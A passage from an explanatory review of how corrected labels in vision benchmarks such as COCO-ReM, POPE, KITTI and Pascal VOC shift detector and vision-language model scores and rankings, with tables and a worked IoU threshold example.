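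Size does not predict which models fall. In the InternVL2.5 family, the two smaller models dropped and the two larger ones rose, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models used their extra capacity to fit label quirks. The other two families show no clear trend.

How often a model answers "yes" predicts the changes in ranking much better. All five models that answered "yes" to more than 52% of the original questions fell in the ranking, and all six that answered "yes" to fewer than 45% rose. A model that tends to answer "yes" is more likely to be marked right when a label is wrongly "yes", and the same answer is marked wrong once the label is corrected.

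The two InternVL2.5 models that fell did repeat more of the wrong labels. In the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, the 26B model's false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111 after the correction, so it must have answered "yes" to at least 51 of the 139 questions wrongly labeled "yes". The 78B model gave only 33 false "yes" answers in total after the correction. But the 26B model also answered "yes" more often when COCO's label was "no", on average to 217 of 1,500 such questions, compared with 64 for the 78B model. Its fall therefore doesn't show that it had learned COCO's labeling habits, because a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same result.

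### Sharper outlines

COCO is best known as a benchmark for object detectors, programs that locate and name each object in an image. Some detectors draw a box around the object, and others produce a mask, which marks every pixel that belongs to it. COCO's annotators made masks by clicking points around an object, and software joined the points with straight lines. The masks were coarse, and because annotators could not erase the inside of a shape, the masks also covered holes, such as those in the handles of scissors.

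In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), Singh, Yadav and colleagues redrew COCO's masks with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a program that outlines whatever object a user points to. They inspected every validation mask and fixed about 900 that SAM had drawn badly. They also added missing objects, mostly from LVIS, a more thorough annotation of the same photographs. The new version, COCO-ReM, has 40,689 objects in its validation set, up from 36,781.

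They then rescored 50 detectors, all trained on the old masks. The measure was average precision (AP), which rises when a detector finds more of the labeled objects and raises fewer false alarms. A predicted mask counts as a match only if it overlaps the labeled one closely enough, as measured by

IoU = (area inside both masks) / (area inside at least one of them).

COCO's AP is an average over ten minimum values of IoU, from 0.50 to 0.95.

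All 50 detectors scored higher on COCO-ReM, and the stronger ones usually gained more. A basic Mask R-CNN built on ResNet-50 rose from 37.1 to 39.1, while the best detector, a version of OneFormer, rose from 52.0 to 59.7. Larger models also gained more within the Cascade ViTDet family, where the versions with 141, 361 and 692 million parameters gained 4.7, 5.4 and 5.7 points. The larger versions also closed a larger share of the gap between their original score and 100.

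Most changes in the ranking were between two types of detector. Region-based detectors such as ViTDet predict a box and then a mask inside it, while query-based detectors such as OneFormer and Mask2Former predict masks without starting from a box. The table shows the eight detectors that scored highest on the original masks.

| Detector | Type | AP, original masks | AP, COCO-ReM | Rank of 50, original → COCO-ReM |
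|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer, InternImage-H | Query-based | 52.0 | 59.7 | 1 → 1 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | Region-based | 51.0 | 56.7 | 2 → 2 |
| ViTDet-H | Region-based | 50.2 | 55.9 | 3 → 5 (tied) |
| Cascade ViTDet-L | Region-based | 50.0 | 55.4 | 4 → 7 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-L | Query-based | 49.7 | 56.4 | 5 → 4 |
| OneFormer, DiNAT-L | Query-based | 49.2 | 56.5 | 6 (tied) → 3 |
| ViTDet-L | Region-based | 49.2 | 54.5 | 6 (tied) → 8 |
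| OneFormer, Swin-L | Query-based | 48.9 | 55.9 | 8 → 5 (tied) |

SAM drew the new masks, so they may favor detectors whose outlines resemble SAM's. But "Segment Anything" had already reported that people preferred SAM's masks to those of a COCO-trained ViTDet, even though ViTDet had the higher COCO score. Singh and colleagues also used ViTDet models to find 1,056 of the missing objects. Any effect of this should have helped ViTDet, yet it did worse relative to other detectors.

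The detectors had nevertheless learned some of COCO's annotation quirks. Singh and colleagues found that the average scores of four strong models fell with the corrected labels in 11 of the 80 classes, including "scissors" and "dining table". The models often filled in the holes in scissors and included the dishes on a table in its mask, as many of the original annotations did.

### Objects that the annotators missed

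For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators relabeled four detection datasets. They marked every object they could see and drew boxes around the marks, and then at least 11 people voted on each object's class. In Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, the annotators found 8.0% more objects in the training images (17,029 instead of 15,774) and 9.2% more in the validation images (17,233 instead of 15,787). In COCO's validation images, they found 40% more (51,487 in total).

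Part of the COCO increase comes from a different labeling convention. COCO lets annotators mark a dense group as a single region, while the new annotators boxed each item, which raised the number of carrot boxes from 371 to 2,039. The new labels also have gaps. In Pascal VOC, they initially lacked 1,075 of the original boxes, and reviewers judged that 1,021 of these showed real objects.

The researchers scored six detectors on both the original and the corrected labels. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN had trained on each dataset's original labels. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever class names a user types in. KITTI is a set of street scenes photographed from a car. The table gives box AP, with ranks in brackets.

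| Detector | COCO, original → new | Pascal VOC, original → new | KITTI, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 → 52.1 (1 → 1) | 80.0 → 73.8 (1 → 1) | 29.2 → 39.4 (4 → 1) |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 → 47.2 (2 → 3) | 70.3 → 64.2 (3 → 4) | 78.5 → 27.3 (1 → 2) |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 → 47.8 (3 → 2) | 74.4 → 67.4 (2 → 2) | 74.7 → 26.7 (2 → 3, tied) |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 (4 → 5) | 61.2 → 55.6 (5 → 5) | 65.3 → 26.7 (3 → 3, tied) |
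| YOLO-World | 44.5 → 43.8 (5 → 4) | 69.6 → 65.4 (4 → 3) | 19.9 → 24.4 (5 → 5) |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 → 28.6 (6 → 6) | 52.8 → 49.2 (6 → 6) | 9.3 → 9.6 (6 → 6) |

With corrected labels on COCO and Pascal VOC, the best and worst detectors kept their ranks, and only detectors with adjacent ranks switched places. But the stronger detectors' lead shrank. On COCO, the top four lost between 3.9 and 5.2 points, and the bottom two lost less than one.

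COCO-ReM had the opposite effect on the same photographs, because it mainly improved the outlines of objects that were already labeled. For the four strong models that Singh and colleagues examined, better outlines alone raised the average score from 49.6 to 57.3, and adding objects from LVIS then lowered it to 55.6. They attribute this drop to the larger number of objects, since COCO's measure tends to favor smaller test sets. The newly labeled objects may also be harder to find. Under Penquitt and colleagues' labels, Grounding DINO's score for small objects fell from 40.1 to 28.0, while its score for large objects hardly changed.

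A much earlier correction also changed the rankings little. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) presents more accurate bounding boxes for a benchmark of pedestrians filmed from a car, and reports only a few rank changes among the methods published by then.

### Models that learned a dataset's conventions

The KITTI results most resemble the ImageNet finding that models trained on a dataset's labels benefit least from corrections. On the corrected labels, the three detectors trained on KITTI lost 39 to 51 points, while Grounding DINO gained ten and moved from fourth place to first. When Penquitt and colleagues retrained the three detectors on the corrected labels, their scores rose by 28 to 34 points on those labels and fell by 36 to 44 on the original ones. The detectors could evidently learn either set of labels, and their original training had fitted them closely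 to KITTI's original labels.

Much of what the models had learned was a labeling convention rather than mistakes. KITTI's original annotators labeled nothing in areas marked as "don't care" regions. The new annotators labeled these areas too, and about 70% of the objects missing from the original training labels were in them. Penquitt and colleagues also had to write their own labeling guidelines for KITTI because they found no explicit ones. In the validation images, the number of labeled sitting people rose from 40 to 229. AP gives each class equal weight, so changes in such a small class can move the overall score a lot.

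The reversal therefore shows that the three detectors depended on KITTI's conventions, but it is weak evidence that they are worse at recognizing objects than Grounding DINO. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or another task. In *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) trained and tested a model on both COCO's labels and their own re-annotation, and likewise concluded that annotation style matters.

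RVL-CDIP, a dataset of scanned documents, has a second test set of different documents, RVL-CDIP-N. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that LayoutLMv3, when trained on the original labels, scored 11.1 points lower on RVL-CDIP-N than on the usual test set. With corrected labels for training and testing, the difference shrank to at most 0.3 points, so label errors probably accounted for most of it. But models that use only the page image still scored 9.0 to 19.7 points lower on RVL-CDIP-N after the correction, so label errors don't explain everything.

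### Why the direction differs

The same correction can help some accurate models and hurt others. Suppose a coarse mask has an IoU of 0.82 with an object's true outline. One detector draws the true outline, another has learned to reproduce the coarse mask exactly, and a third draws a poor mask that has an IoU of 0.72 with both. The table shows how many of COCO's ten overlap thresholds each detector passes.

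| Detector | Coarse label | Precise label |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the true outline | 7 | 10 |
| Reproduces the coarse mask | 10 | 7 |
| Draws a poor mask | 5 | 5 |

A precise label increases the first detector's lead over the third from two thresholds to five, and it reverses the order of the first two. Which effect dominates depends on whether models can predict the label's errors. Even a large network can't learn to reproduce the exact points where an annotator clicked, because they are largely unpredictable, so coarse outlines mostly lowered the scores of accurate detectors. The labels consistently omitted the holes in scissors, and the detectors learned to omit them too.

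Adding missing labels can also raise or lower a detector's score. If the detector had found the unlabeled object, its detection changes from a false alarm to a correct one, which is probably why Grounding DINO gained on KITTI. If it had overlooked the object, the miss now counts and its score falls. That happened more often on COCO, where many of the added objects were small.

These results count against a general rule that smaller models do better on corrected labels. Larger ViTDet models gained more than smaller ones, and the two largest InternVL2.5 models rose while the two smaller ones fell. Training on a dataset's original labels is a better sign than size that a model will do worse on corrected ones, but it isn't reliable either. All 50 detectors in the COCO-ReM study had trained on COCO's flawed masks, and the strongest still gained the most from the corrected masks.
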